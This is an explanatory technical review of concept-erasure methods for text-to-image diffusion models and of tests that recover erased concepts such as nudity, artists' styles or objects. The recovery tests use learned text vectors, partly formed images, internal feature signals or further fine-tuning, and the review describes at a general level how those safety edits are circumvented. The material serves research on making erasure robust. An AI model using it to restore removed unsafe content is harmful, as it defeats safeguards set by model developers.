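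These scores are hard to interpret on their own because the recognition models often missed differences that people could see. Human judges rated 6.2 per cent of a sample of pairs as clear successes, while the automatic method rated 0.5 per cent that way. But the judges also found the excluded thing still visible in 87.3 per cent of the negated pictures from FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512, so those two models do usually fail to leave it out. The judges did not check the commercial systems.

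The open models did best when an ordinary word described the alternative, such as "dirty" for "not clean", and worst with phrases such as "no streetlights". Gautam and colleagues compared pictures from prompts that asked for a thing with pictures from prompts that negated it, and the thing almost never appeared only in the picture from the negated prompt. Guo and Du's example of the scientist is consistent with this, because they compared the negated prompt with one that didn't mention glasses.

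Guo and Du set a harder task, which was to remove an essential part of an object, such as the wheels of a bicycle. Their 200 pairs of prompts can also be used to compare negation in the prompt with a separate negative prompt. A vision-language model judged whether the part was missing.

| Generator and method | Share of pictures without the excluded part |
|---|---|
| Qwen-Image, exclusion written in the prompt | 10% |
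| Qwen-Image, negative prompt | 19% |
| Few-step model, no negative prompt | 19.5% |
| 28-step model, negative prompt | 30% |
| Few-step model, Guo and Du's method at its stronger setting | 54.5% |
| Nano Banana | 49.8% |
| GPT-4o | 70.5% |

Their method is for fast generators that need eight steps or fewer. These generally run without the guidance formula, so they can't use an ordinary negative prompt. The method instead adds the negative prompt's tokens to the attention layers and reverses the sign of their values. A region that looks like a wheel still matches the token for "wheels" through the token's key, but receives the token's value with the sign reversed. When Guo and Du reversed the whole text vector, which also changes the key, it had almost no effect.

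The assistants may have much less trouble with everyday negation than these hard cases suggest. In *UniGenBench++* (2025), DALL-E 3 passed 59 per cent of the negation checks on short English prompts and Imagen 4 Fast passed 69 per cent. On long English prompts, GPT-4o and its 1.5 version scored about 94 to 95 per cent in a broader grammar category that combines negation with pronouns and consistency, while Qwen-Image scored 74 per cent. With scores that high, the two GPT-4o versions are unlikely to fail often on negation unless it makes up a small part of the category. An assistant could be rewriting "a street with no cars" as "an empty street" before it draws, but none of these tests measures rewriting separately from drawing.

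## How do removal methods use the prompt to find a concept?

Most concept erasure methods change the generator's weights, unlike negative prompts. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) distinguishes fine-tuning from closed-form edits, which compute new weights directly from a formula. It also covers methods that only intervene during generation. Both kinds of weight edit need a way to specify the concept, usually by its name. The name determines which prompts fine-tuning uses or which text vectors the formula redirects.

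### Training against a name

ESD, short for Erased Stable Diffusion, is the method that Gandikota and colleagues used to erase Van Gogh's style. Its goal is a model that produces an image $x$ less often the better the concept $c$ describes it:

$$p_{\text{new}}(x) \propto \frac{p(x)}{p(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Here $p$ is the original model and $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose two images are equally common, but "Van Gogh" is ten times as probable a description of the first as of the second. The first image then gets a tenth of the second's weight at $\eta = 1$ and a thousandth at $\eta = 3$.

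The network can't learn from this formula directly, because it predicts noise and not probabilities. Bayes' rule gives $p(c \mid x) = p(x \mid c)\,p(c)/p(x)$. Substituting this, taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to the image removes $p(c)$, which doesn't depend on the image, and leaves

$$\nabla \log p_{\text{new}}(x) = \nabla \log p(x) - \eta\,\big(\nabla \log p(x \mid c) - \nabla \log p(x)\big)$$

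Each gradient is the direction in which the image becomes more probable. For a noisy image, an ideal noise prediction equals this gradient multiplied by a negative number that depends only on the noise level. The gradients can therefore give way to noise predictions:

$$e_{\text{target}} = e_{\text{empty}} - \eta\,(e_{\text{concept}} - e_{\text{empty}})$$

This is the formula for classifier-free guidance with a scale of $-\eta$. (The step from finished images to noisy ones isn't exact, so the formula again explains the intention better than the result.)

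If one number in the noise prediction is 0.2 with the empty prompt and 0.5 with "Van Gogh", the training target at $\eta = 1$ is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. If the model learns this and its empty-prompt prediction stays the same, ordinary guidance at a scale of 7.5 gives 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.1 − 0.2) = −2.05 for the prompt "Van Gogh", compared with 2.45 from the original model. Guidance now amplifies the shift away from the style, moving the prediction 2.25 below the empty-prompt value instead of 2.25 above it.

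Training uses a frozen copy of the original model and a copy whose weights can change. Each update has three steps:

1. The changing copy starts to generate a picture from the prompt "Van Gogh" and stops partway, which gives a partly formed image $x_t$.
2. The frozen copy predicts the noise in $x_t$ with "Van Gogh" and with the empty prompt, and the formula combines the two predictions into a target.
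3. The changing copy predicts the noise in $x_t$ with "Van Gogh", and the update reduces the squared distance to the target.

The quantity to reduce is

$$\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - e_{\text{target}} \rVert^2$$

The concept's name appears in all three steps. The loss compares the changing copy's prediction with the target only when the copy's prompt is $c$, so it can fall to zero regardless of how the model responds to the title of a Van Gogh painting. The loss also has no term to protect similar concepts, which *CRCE* (2025) identifies as the method's main limitation.

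ESD has two variants that use the same loss but change different layers. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, and Gandikota and colleagues recommend it for named styles. ESD-u changes all the other layers of the U-Net, and they recommend it for nudity because those layers help to form a concept even when the prompt doesn't name it. Erasing Van Gogh with ESD-u also removed parts of his style from pictures in other artists' styles. The choice of layers therefore affects how far an erasure spreads, even when the training uses the same name.

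Training on a single word can affect many other prompts. Gandikota and colleagues trained ESD-u on the word "nudity" and tested it on the 4,703 user prompts from *Safe Latent Diffusion*, many of which don't mention nudity. The number of images with exposed body parts fell from 796 to 134. Raising $\eta$ from 1 to 10 increased the reduction from 83 to 92 per cent, but did much more harm to pictures of ordinary objects.

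### Redirecting the name or ignoring it

ESD pushes the generator away from a concept without specifying what to draw instead. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023) has the person editing the model choose a replacement, called the anchor. The anchor is usually a broader concept, such as "cat" for Grumpy Cat or "painting" for Van Gogh. Training then makes the model respond to the name of the unwanted concept as it would to the anchor's.

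To erase Grumpy Cat, researchers had ChatGPT write 200 prompts about cats and used the original generator to make 1,000 pictures from them. They then replaced "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" in each prompt to create a target prompt. During training, the network received one of these pictures with noise added, and the update moved its prediction for "a photo of a Grumpy Cat" closer to its prediction for "a photo of a cat". A second loss term continued ordinary training on the cat prompts, because "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat". The process took about five minutes.

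All the training pictures show ordinary cats, so the network never trains on a partly formed picture of Grumpy Cat. Kumari and colleagues also tried a version that trains on pictures of the target. This version worked slightly better for styles and worse for particular characters. It could also remove some famous paintings that the standard version did not.

Kumari and colleagues acknowledge that the standard version cannot rule out a "different, distant text prompt" that still produces the target. After they erased Van Gogh, for example, the generator could still produce *The Starry Night*. Their remedy is to add the painting to the targets once someone notices the problem.

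They had to extend the list in the same way when they used the method on memorised training images. They wanted a prompt that reproduces a training image to behave like other prompts for similar content. ChatGPT wrote the alternatives, but many produced the same copied image. The researchers had it write more paraphrases, added the three that reproduced the image most often to the list of targets, and used the ten that did so least often as anchors. Across eight memorised images, the share of pictures that closely matched the training image fell from 60.1 to 0.3 per cent. That figure comes from the original target prompts, so it doesn't measure how well the change carries over to other wordings.

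*Forget-Me-Not* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reduces the image's attention to the concept's words. The editor supplies a few pictures of the concept, a prompt that names it and the positions of its words in the prompt. The network processes a noisy version of a picture with this prompt, and training shrinks the squared attention weights on those words. Training takes as few as 35 updates, or about 30 seconds, and needs no replacement concept.

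The method may leave other ways for the text to affect the picture. A region's attention weights add up to 1, so any weight the name loses goes to other tokens. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, these include the repeated end markers, which can contain information from the whole prompt. Zhang and colleagues aim to break the link between the words and the picture, defining forgetting as separating "concept prompts and visual contents". They also note that listing every prompt and synonym for a concept is almost impossible.

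### Editing cross-attention with a formula

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) presents UCE, a method that needs no training. UCE edits the two matrices in each cross-attention layer that turn a text vector into a key and a value. Both operations are matrix multiplications, so a formula can give the best new matrices directly. The edit takes less than a minute.

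The editor writes an edit list $E$ and a preserve list $P$. Each text vector $c_i$ on the edit list comes with a replacement $c_i^*$, which may be the vector for another concept, such as "art" for an artist's name, or for the empty prompt, as with nudity. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write the objective for the new matrix $W$ as

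$$\min_W \sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - W^{\text{old}} c_i^* \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j \rVert^2 + \lambda_2 \lVert W - W^{\text{old}} \rVert^2$$

The first sum is small when each text on the edit list gives the output that its replacement used to give. The second is small when the preserved texts give their old outputs. The last term limits the overall change to the matrix. Setting the derivative to zero gives

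$$W = W^{\text{old}} \Big( \sum_{E} c_i^* c_i^T + \lambda_1 \sum_{P} c_j c_j^T + \lambda_2 I \Big) \Big( \sum_{E} c_i c_i^T + \lambda_1 \sum_{P} c_j c_j^T + \lambda_2 I \Big)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The last term also makes the formula usable with short lists. Text vectors in Stable Diffusion 1.5 have 768 numbers, and without that term the second bracket would have no inverse unless the lists contained at least 768 sufficiently different vectors. When the preserve list is empty, UCE reduces to TIME, an earlier method for changing a generator's default assumptions, such as that roses are red.

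A small example shows what the edit does to texts on neither list. Suppose that text vectors have only three numbers and that the matrix produces two. The first output is the strength of the style to be erased and the second is the strength of another artist's style. The name of the artist to be erased has the vector (1, 0, 0), the title of one of that artist's paintings has (0, 1, 0), and the other artist's name has (0, 0, 1). The name and the title have nothing in common as vectors, but both evoke the same style:

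$$W^{\text{old}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The editor puts the artist's name on the edit list with a replacement of zero, so that it should evoke nothing, and puts the other artist on the preserve list. With both $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ at 0.1, the values that Gong and colleagues use, the formula gives

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.09 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

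Only the response to the name has changed, from 1 to 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09. The other artist's style is intact. The table also includes a phrase whose vector partly overlaps the name's.

| Text | Vector | On which list | Strength of the style before | Strength after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artist's name | (1, 0, 0) | edit | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Title of a painting | (0, 1, 0) | neither | 1.00 | 1.00 |
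| Overlapping phrase | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | neither | 1.40 | 0.85 |

The title works exactly as before because nobody listed it and its vector doesn't overlap the name's. The overlapping phrase loses the part of its effect that came through the same direction as the name. For a single erased text $c$ and an empty preserve list, the new output for any text vector $x$ is

$$Wx = W^{\text{old}}x - \frac{c \cdot x}{\lVert c \rVert^2 + \lambda_2}\, W^{\text{old}}(c - c^*)$$

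The product $c \cdot x$ measures the overlap, and when it is zero the output doesn't change. The text's meaning to a person matters only if it affects this overlap.

The same rule explains some of the collateral damage, because a harmless phrase that overlaps the name changes as much as a synonym with the same overlap. The preserve list reduces this damage. In the example, the other artist would have been safe without the list because that name doesn't overlap the erased one, but artists' names probably overlap more in a real text encoder. When Gandikota and colleagues erased ten artists, they had to preserve at least 500 others to leave the artists on neither list almost unaffected.

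Real text vectors are rarely completely unrelated, and a picture depends on many layers, so erasing a name would probably weaken the response to a real title at least slightly. The example shows only that the formula can remove the response to a name without weakening another way of prompting the same style.

*Empty SPACE* (Novello and Tonello, 2026) reports that closed-form edits are less effective on Stable Diffusion XL than on the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.5. The paper's alternative repeats a similar edit while setting 80 to 90 per cent of the cross-attention weights to zero, and it erased concepts more effectively.

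### Scaling to a hundred concepts

UCE erased 100 artists with a modest loss in how well ordinary pictures matched their prompts, but erasing 500 badly damaged the generator. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combines a closed-form edit with training to erase up to 100 concepts and to address a weakness in methods that change only the response to a concept's name.

The weakness is that the text encoder spreads information about the name to other tokens. Lu and colleagues replaced the vector for "puppy" with the vector for the end marker, and the original generator still drew a puppy. MACE therefore begins with the words around the name. For a prompt containing "airplane", it computes the keys and values that the surrounding words would have if the prompt said "sky" instead. A formula much like UCE's then edits the matrices so that the surrounding words produce those keys and values even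 when the prompt says "airplane". This step doesn't change the name's own key and value.

Next, MACE trains a small module for each concept, called a LoRA, which is a correction to a large matrix made by multiplying two thin ones. For a 768 by 320 matrix, a correction of rank 4 needs 4,352 numbers instead of 245,760. The original generator draws eight pictures of the concept, and a segmentation model marks where the concept appears. As in Forget-Me-Not, training then lowers the attention to the concept's words, but only inside the marked area.

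This training concentrates on light noise, mainly steps 200 to 400 out of 1,000, because a change made later in generation can target one person's features. Early in generation, portraits of Paul Walker and Paul Wesley are both just a vague face, so a change at that stage could affect everyone called Paul.

The last task is to combine the modules. Lu and colleagues found that the modules interfered with one another when added as a weighted sum, so they instead use a formula to find a single matrix that gives, for each target phrase, the output of that phrase's own module. The formula also keeps outputs close to the originals for a large set of preserved text vectors, which by default come from MS-COCO captions. Lu and colleagues report that MACE blocks synonyms without a list of them, although nothing in this formula requires MACE to do so.

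Some removal methods are specific to diffusion models. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that UCE can work in any generator with suitable cross-attention matrices, but that MACE can't work in autoregressive generators because it trains at particular noise levels.

### Widening the set of texts

After a model's link to a concept's name is erased, other text may still make it generate the concept. RECE, AdvUnlearn and STEREO automatically search for such text so that they can erase its link to the concept too.

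RECE is Gong and colleagues' extension of UCE. After a UCE edit, it looks for a text vector that still evokes the concept in the edited model, applies the edit to that vector too, and repeats. The vector doesn't have to correspond to any phrase a person could type, so the search goes beyond synonyms. Erasing the vectors at full strength badly damaged unrelated pictures, so RECE keeps them small.

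With its extra rounds, RECE removed more nudity than UCE. On the same 4,703 prompts, a detector counted 646 exposed body parts in pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 186 after UCE and 66 after RECE. The full edit takes about three seconds. For ordinary captions, RECE's pictures differed slightly more from the original model's than UCE's did.

*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdvUnlearn. The method adapts a technique that makes image classifiers more reliable by training them on inputs that fool them. AdvUnlearn repeatedly searches for prompts that still make the current model draw the concept, then applies ESD's loss to those prompts instead of just the concept's name.

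On its own, this lowered the share of difficult prompts that still produced nudity from 73 per cent with ordinary ESD to 43 per cent, but it made the pictures much worse, raising FID from 18.2 to 26.5. Zhang and colleagues therefore also trained the model to keep its predictions close to the original ones on a set of ordinary prompts. They found that changing the text encoder balanced erasure and picture quality better than changing the U-Net, and other generators can reuse the changed encoder. *TEA* (2026), a later method that also changes only the text encoder, reaches similar levels of erasure on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with better picture quality and without AdvUnlearn's computationally intensive search.

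STEREO first searches for texts that strongly evoke the concept, then trains the model against them in a single round. According to *SuMa* (2025), STEREO withstands a type of test that AdvUnlearn fails, but produces worse pictures. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) also finds that STEREO considerably harms concepts that were meant to stay, and suggests that other erasure methods could reuse its search.

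### Changing the text encoder

AdvUnlearn's results suggest that the text encoder is a good place to erase a concept. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) introduces HiRM, which changes even less of the model than AdvUnlearn does. It updates only the first of the CLIP text encoder's blocks, the layers that process a prompt one after another. Earlier research had traced visual attributes such as style to that block.

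Lee and colleagues first tried pushing the output of the encoder's first block in a random direction whenever the prompt contained the target. This cut nudity from 24.8 per cent of test pictures to 0.75 per cent, but ordinary pictures matched their prompts much less closely, with the CLIP score falling from 0.310 to 0.187. They attribute this decline to the first block handling basic features that many concepts share, which the encoder assembles into a specific meaning only in later blocks.

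HiRM therefore changes the weights of the first block but measures the result at the last one:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - k\,r_t \rVert^2$$

Here $h_t$ is the final vector for token $t$, $T$ is the number of tokens, $r_t$ is the direction the vector should take, and $k$ sets its length. The direction can be random or can come from a broader concept, such as "painting" for Van Gogh. The editor still has to specify the target in words. For nudity, Lee and colleagues used a list of nine terms.

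When HiRM used broader concepts as replacements, the target style disappeared from 96.2 per cent of pictures on a standard test, and 92.7 per cent of pictures in other styles still showed the style requested. HiRM used no list of concepts to preserve.

The changed encoder also works in FLUX.1 dev, which uses CLIP alongside the T5 text encoder. On three sets of prompts designed to produce nudity, inserting the changed encoder reduced the share of pictures containing nudity from about 88 per cent to between 38 and 44 per cent. Ordinary pictures matched their prompts as well as before. Some of the remaining nudity presumably comes through T5, which HiRM leaves unchanged. Combining HiRM with a version of ESD for FLUX reduced the share to between 4 and 13 per cent, compared with 33 to 41 per cent for ESD alone. The two methods change different parts of the model, so one can remove some of the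 nudity that the other leaves.

HiRM clearly shows the limits of erasing a concept by name. It edits the text encoder so that the target's name no longer produces the original text vectors. The image network's weights are unchanged, so it can still draw the target if given those vectors.

### Texts outside the list

The objectives of these methods differ in detail, but most have roughly the form

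$$\sum_{c \in E} L_{\text{erase}}(\theta, c) + \lambda \sum_{c \in P} L_{\text{keep}}(\theta, c)$$

with one loss for texts that should stop working and another for texts that should keep working. ESD has a single text in $E$ and nothing in $P$. UCE takes both lists from the editor, and AdvUnlearn adds to $E$ as it trains. A text on neither list contributes nothing to the total. Two edited models can therefore have exactly the same loss even though one still draws the concept from an unlisted text and the other doesn't.

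A complete list of prompts isn't feasible. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has room for 75 tokens between the start and end markers, and with a vocabulary of 49,152 that allows about $10^{352}$ sequences. Almost all of them are nonsense to a person, but nonsense can still affect the image.

Erasure can also work on unlisted texts, though this isn't guaranteed. All texts pass through the same weights, so a change made for one usually affects others. To test this, Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-x to erase five paraphrases of the Eiffel Tower, such as "Famous Tower in Paris", then prompted for the tower by name. It appeared in 79 of 100 pictures from the original model and in an average of 38 from the edited ones, a substantial drop that still left about half of the towers. They report similar results when they erased the name and prompted with paraphrases, and conclude that ESD responds to the meaning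 of a text and not just its wording.

Removal carried over less in other tests. *Receler* (2023) shows examples in which ESD and UCE failed to remove an object from pictures when the prompt described it without naming it. When Kumari and colleagues changed only the target's entry in the text encoder, slight misspellings often still produced the concept. Changing the cross-attention layers largely prevented this.

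Searching for more texts extends the coverage, but mainly to the kinds of text the search can find. In *BARRIER* (2026), AdvUnlearn resisted two kinds of difficult text well but did much worse with another type of input, while STEREO resisted all three. A better search can therefore close gaps that a weaker one leaves, but passing these tests does not guarantee that a method will work on inputs that neither the search nor the tests included.

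The protection for other concepts has the same limit. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) points out that most fine-tuning methods encourage preservation by adding a term to the loss, but nothing in the structure of the edit enforces it. An unlisted concept may change even if every concept on the preserve list stays the same.

A low loss on the target concept can mean that the generator has lost the ability to draw the concept, or only that it has stopped drawing it in response to the listed texts. Telling these apart requires a recovery test with a cue that the training didn't use.

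## Is an erased concept gone, or only cut off from its name?

Many of the erasure methods that researchers have tested leave a generator with much of its ability to draw the target concept. Methods that edit only the cross-attention layers usually leave the most. The exact amount is uncertain because a recovery test has to use some cue besides an ordinary prompt, and that cue can supply part of the concept to the model.

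### Avoiding a concept or removing it

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025; not the team behind MACE) distinguishes two ways an edit might work. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit redirects the generator so that the concept's name produces a different picture. In destruction-based removal, the name still guides the generator as before, but the edit makes pictures of the concept less likely whatever the prompt.

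For an ideal network, the probability of an image $x$ given a prompt $c$ is

$$p(x \mid c) \propto p(x)\,p(c \mid x)$$

Avoidance changes $p(c \mid x)$, so the name no longer makes pictures of the concept more likely. Removal lowers $p(x)$ for those pictures. Either change can keep the concept from appearing when a user types its name.

Suppose that a generator running without a prompt draws a church in one of every 1,000 pictures, and that adding the word "church" multiplies the odds by 100,000. The prompt then produces a church about 99 per cent of the time. Avoidance might cut the multiplier to 1, so that the prompt produces a church in one of every 1,000 pictures. Removal might keep the multiplier but lower the unprompted rate to one in a billion, so that the prompt produces a church in one of every 10,000. Both rates are so low that testing with the word "church" would hardly distinguish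 the two edited models.

If the word is replaced with a faint outline of a church that also multiplies the odds by 100,000, the model that only avoids churches again draws one 99 per cent of the time, while the other model still draws one only once in 10,000 images. An outline clear enough to multiply the odds by 100 billion would make the second model draw churches too. Removal is therefore a matter of degree, and Lu and colleagues define it as lowering the likelihood that a model generates the concept, "potentially removing it entirely".

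Someone could measure $p(x)$ by generating pictures with an empty prompt and counting the churches. At a rate of one in 1,000, finding a handful would take thousands of pictures. Recovery tests use a cue because it is much quicker.

### What other cues recover

Lu and colleagues erased ten objects and three styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods. The objects included a church, a golf ball and an English springer spaniel, and the styles were those of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. Five of the methods were UCE, RECE, STEREO and the two variants of ESD. The sixth, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training so that the model gets worse at predicting the noise in pictures of the concept. The seventh, task vectors, subtracts the weight change that extra training on the concept would cause.

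They then tried several cues:

- a learned text vector, which a search has fitted to pictures of the concept
- a partly formed image that the original model began, after 5 or 10 of 50 steps
- a picture of the concept with a square missing from the middle
- extra random noise during generation, with the ordinary prompt

An image classifier checked the results for the ten objects. The preprint's figures are the percentages of pictures in which the classifier recognised the erased object, except in the last column, which shows how often it recognised objects that were meant to stay.

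| Method | Ordinary prompt | Learned vector | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | Missing square | Extra noise | Other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 69.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 69.1 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 68.2 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 68.5 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| Task vectors | 2.2 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 66.8 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
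| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 63.8 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 61.7 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

All seven methods appear to work when tested with ordinary prompts. But when given a learned vector, the UCE model draws the erased objects almost as often as the original model does (about 78 per cent), and the ESD-x and RECE models do so only somewhat less often. Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods avoid the concept rather than remove it, which is the natural interpretation of the results for these three methods.

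ESD-x and ESD-u differ only in the layers they change. A learned vector recovers the erased object about twice as often after ESD-x, which edits cross-attention, as after ESD-u. This fits the idea that editing cross-attention mostly affects access to the concept, although a learned vector still often recovers the object after ESD-u.

The partly formed images are good evidence because the cue is so faint. After five steps, the image is still mostly noise, yet the UCE model turned it into the erased object 43 per cent of the time. The early steps settle much of a picture's content, though, so the original model had already partly determined the result. But the gradient ascent and task vector models rarely turned the same kind of beginning into the erased object, so the beginning alone doesn't guarantee that the object will appear.

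Gradient ascent comes closest to removal but also does the most damage. The model recognisably draws only 52.2 per cent of the objects that were meant to stay. Some of its low recovery scores may reflect this general damage, since a generator that drew everything badly would pass every recovery test. Damage can't be the whole explanation, because the model still draws other objects about half the time and the erased one almost never. STEREO has the same problem. Its training also searches for texts that evoke the concept, so its resistance to a learned vector is weaker evidence that it resists other kinds of cue. STEREO's score rises from 3.2 to 21.2 per cent when the original model runs for ten steps instead of five.

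The figures for extra noise, by contrast, greatly overstate how often a model draws the concept. The researchers made 24 pictures for each prompt and kept the one that best matched the concept according to CLIP. A model that drew the concept in just 1 per cent of independent attempts would still draw it at least once in 24 attempts about 21 per cent of the time. The test can still show that a model sometimes draws the concept.

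Lu and colleagues also looked at what the models drew in place of the concept as the edit grew stronger. Gradient ascent and task vectors tended to settle on one consistent replacement, while the replacements from ESD varied. They reason that if the name still guides the generator, it should lead to the nearest thing the generator can still draw. This is weaker evidence than the recovery tests because, as the researchers accept, avoidance can also produce a consistent replacement. For example, a method that maps Grumpy Cat to ordinary cats would do so by design, even though it only redirects the name.

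### When the classifier sees the surroundings

Every method, including gradient ascent, scores above 60 per cent in the column for the missing square. But this column is the least reliable in the table, so these scores are weak evidence that no method removes anything.

The classifier was given the whole picture, but the square that the erased model filled in covers only about 19 per cent of it. The rest was an intact picture of the concept. Lu and colleagues describe gradient ascent and STEREO as painting little or nothing meaningful in the square, yet those two models score 61.7 and 63.8 per cent, so most of that score must come from the surroundings.

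The CLIP scores for the filled square alone are a better measure. The original model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, task vectors 25.9 and STEREO 22.7. In one example, the model edited with task vectors filled in a recognisable piece of *The Starry Night*, even though it resists a learned vector well. These scores would be easier to interpret next to the score for a square filled with something unrelated. For the classifier, the obvious control is the same picture with the square left blank.

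Tests in which the generator draws the whole picture have a similar problem, because a classifier can respond to a texture or a part even when the concept itself is absent.

### Adding a signal inside the network

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, kept the prompt the same and intervened inside the network instead. Their method, SAE-Audit, uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a short list of active features. It finds features that respond to a concept in the original model and respond less after erasure. While the erased model generates an image, SAE-Audit adds a fixed signal to it, based on the original model's response. The signal doesn't change with the prompt or the seed, so it can't be tailored to one picture.

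The test covers thirteen concepts and six methods: UCE, MACE, both variants of ESD, and the newer SPEED and SDErasure. Of the 78 combinations, 67 had enough cases in which the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew the concept and the erased model didn't. For each of these 67, the researchers compared the signal with a control that gave the same values to randomly chosen features. The table shows the percentage of pictures in which a detector found the concept, for some of the combinations. The random control never exceeded 8 per cent in the combinations shown.

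| Concept | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 74 | 10 | 76 | 62 |
| Truck | 96 | 79 | 62 | 34 |
| Fire hydrant | 69 | 18 | 92 | 56 |
| Van Gogh | 12 | 0 | 15 | not tested |
| Monet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seurat | 94 | 55 | 78 | 91 |
| Pikachu | 9 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Spider-Man | 24 | 4 | 55 | 3 |

A combination counted as recovered if its signal beat the random control by at least 20 percentage points. By that measure, 26 of 28 combinations involving objects or nudity were recovered, but only 14 of 39 involving styles, characters or logos. Seurat's was the only style recovered, and even that result is uncertain, because a check of two Seurat cases found that the detector's answer depended on whether "pointillism" was also available as a label.

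For most of these concepts, less can again be recovered after erasure with ESD-u than with ESD-x. Two quite different tests give this result, so it is less likely to be an artifact of either one.

The size of the effect is less certain. Shi and colleagues call this part of their study exploratory. They tried two ways of choosing where to intervene on every combination and counted the better result, and earlier test results had influenced some of their choices. Using only one of the two ways, they recovered 22 or 37 combinations instead of 40. When they fixed everything in advance and tested cats after UCE on new scenes, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures (15 per cent), compared with none of 48 for the random control. That difference is still unlikely to be chance, but the rate is far below the earlier 76 per cent.

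Human judgments are more encouraging for the method. Three people checked a sample of pictures from the cat model for a recognisable cat and the scene in the prompt. Ten of 20 pictures made with the signal passed, compared with one of 20 made with the random control. In a small trial on FLUX.1 schnell with the English springer erased, 11 of 48 pictures passed with the signal and 8 of 48 with a random control, a difference that chance could easily produce.

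The detector sometimes counted a cat as present when the picture showed only cat fur. In several bicycle tests, repeated bicycle frames filled the picture and displaced the person specified in the prompt. Of the 40 recovered combinations, 31 also passed an automatic check that the pictures still resembled the intended scene, but that check doesn't establish that the object is there.

Shi and colleagues also tried the extra-noise test, keeping one picture per prompt instead of the best of many. The average success rate was 4 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for random signals and 40 per cent for their own method at the same set of locations. The erased models and detectors differ from those in the 2025 study, so this result doesn't directly correct its figures, but it suggests that choosing the best picture accounted for a large part of them.

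### Retraining an erased model

*Erased or Dormant?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) tested models edited with UCE or ESD by briefly training them further. One kind of training pushed the model back towards the concept, and the other used example pictures and a method called DreamBooth. The figures are average classifier accuracies for ten objects, in per cent.

| Erasure method | Original model | After erasure | After training towards the concept | After training on examples |
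|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.88 | 0.48 | 76.68 | 46.98 |
| UCE | 74.88 | 11.24 | 48.80 | 58.25 |

(The paper's text gives the average as 59.03 per cent, but its table gives 48.80, which matches the ten results listed there.) In a timing test with one object, each kind of retraining took less than seven minutes on a single graphics card. Liu and Zhang conclude that the edits suppress concepts without eliminating them.

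Anyone who releases the weights of an erased model should expect that others can restore the concept through further training. But such a recovery is much less useful as evidence of what the erased model still contains, because training can also add a concept that a model never had. DreamBooth exists for this purpose, and people use it to teach a generator about a particular dog or person that didn't appear in its training data.

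The results for styles suggest that training on examples supplied much of what the models seemed to recover. After this training, the ESD models' average similarity to the erased style was 0.666, compared with 0.219 for the original model. For Caravaggio, it was 0.971, compared with 0.226. A model can't recover more of a style than it had before the erasure, so much of this score must come from the new training or from the way the score works.

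The test can also fail in the opposite direction. UCE erased golf balls badly, and the edited model still drew them in 68.5 per cent of pictures. After training on examples, the figure was 15 per cent, which taken alone would wrongly suggest that golf balls were mostly gone.

Training towards the concept has a different problem: the formula for its targets appears to use the original model's predictions, while the text describes the targets as signals within the erased model. If they come from the original model, retraining copies back what the edit removed, and the return to almost exactly the original accuracy after ESD would be unsurprising.

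A better test would be to give the same training to an erased model and a model that never learned the concept, then compare how quickly they improve. Any head start for the erased model would be evidence that something remained. Liu and Zhang report no such comparison. Training on unrelated data would also help, since it can't supply the concept. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) describes an earlier study in which an erased concept reappeared after training on unrelated data. That is stronger evidence that the knowledge survived, at least in the models that study used.

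### Does the cue supply the missing content?

The same objection applies to every recovery test, though more strongly to some than to others. Researchers have run many searches for inputs that defeat erasure. The successful ones show that the concept can return, but not always that it came from the edited model.

One way to judge a cue is by how much information it can hold. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, a single text vector has only about a twentieth as many numbers as the grid that becomes the picture, so the network has to supply most of the detail. Starting noise has as many numbers as the finished grid. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) reports that erased models can reproduce pictures of the erased concept from suitable starting noise. That alone would prove little, because the noise could hold much of the detail itself. The more useful finding is that, for many erasure methods, the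 noise needed was about as ordinary as what the unedited model needed.

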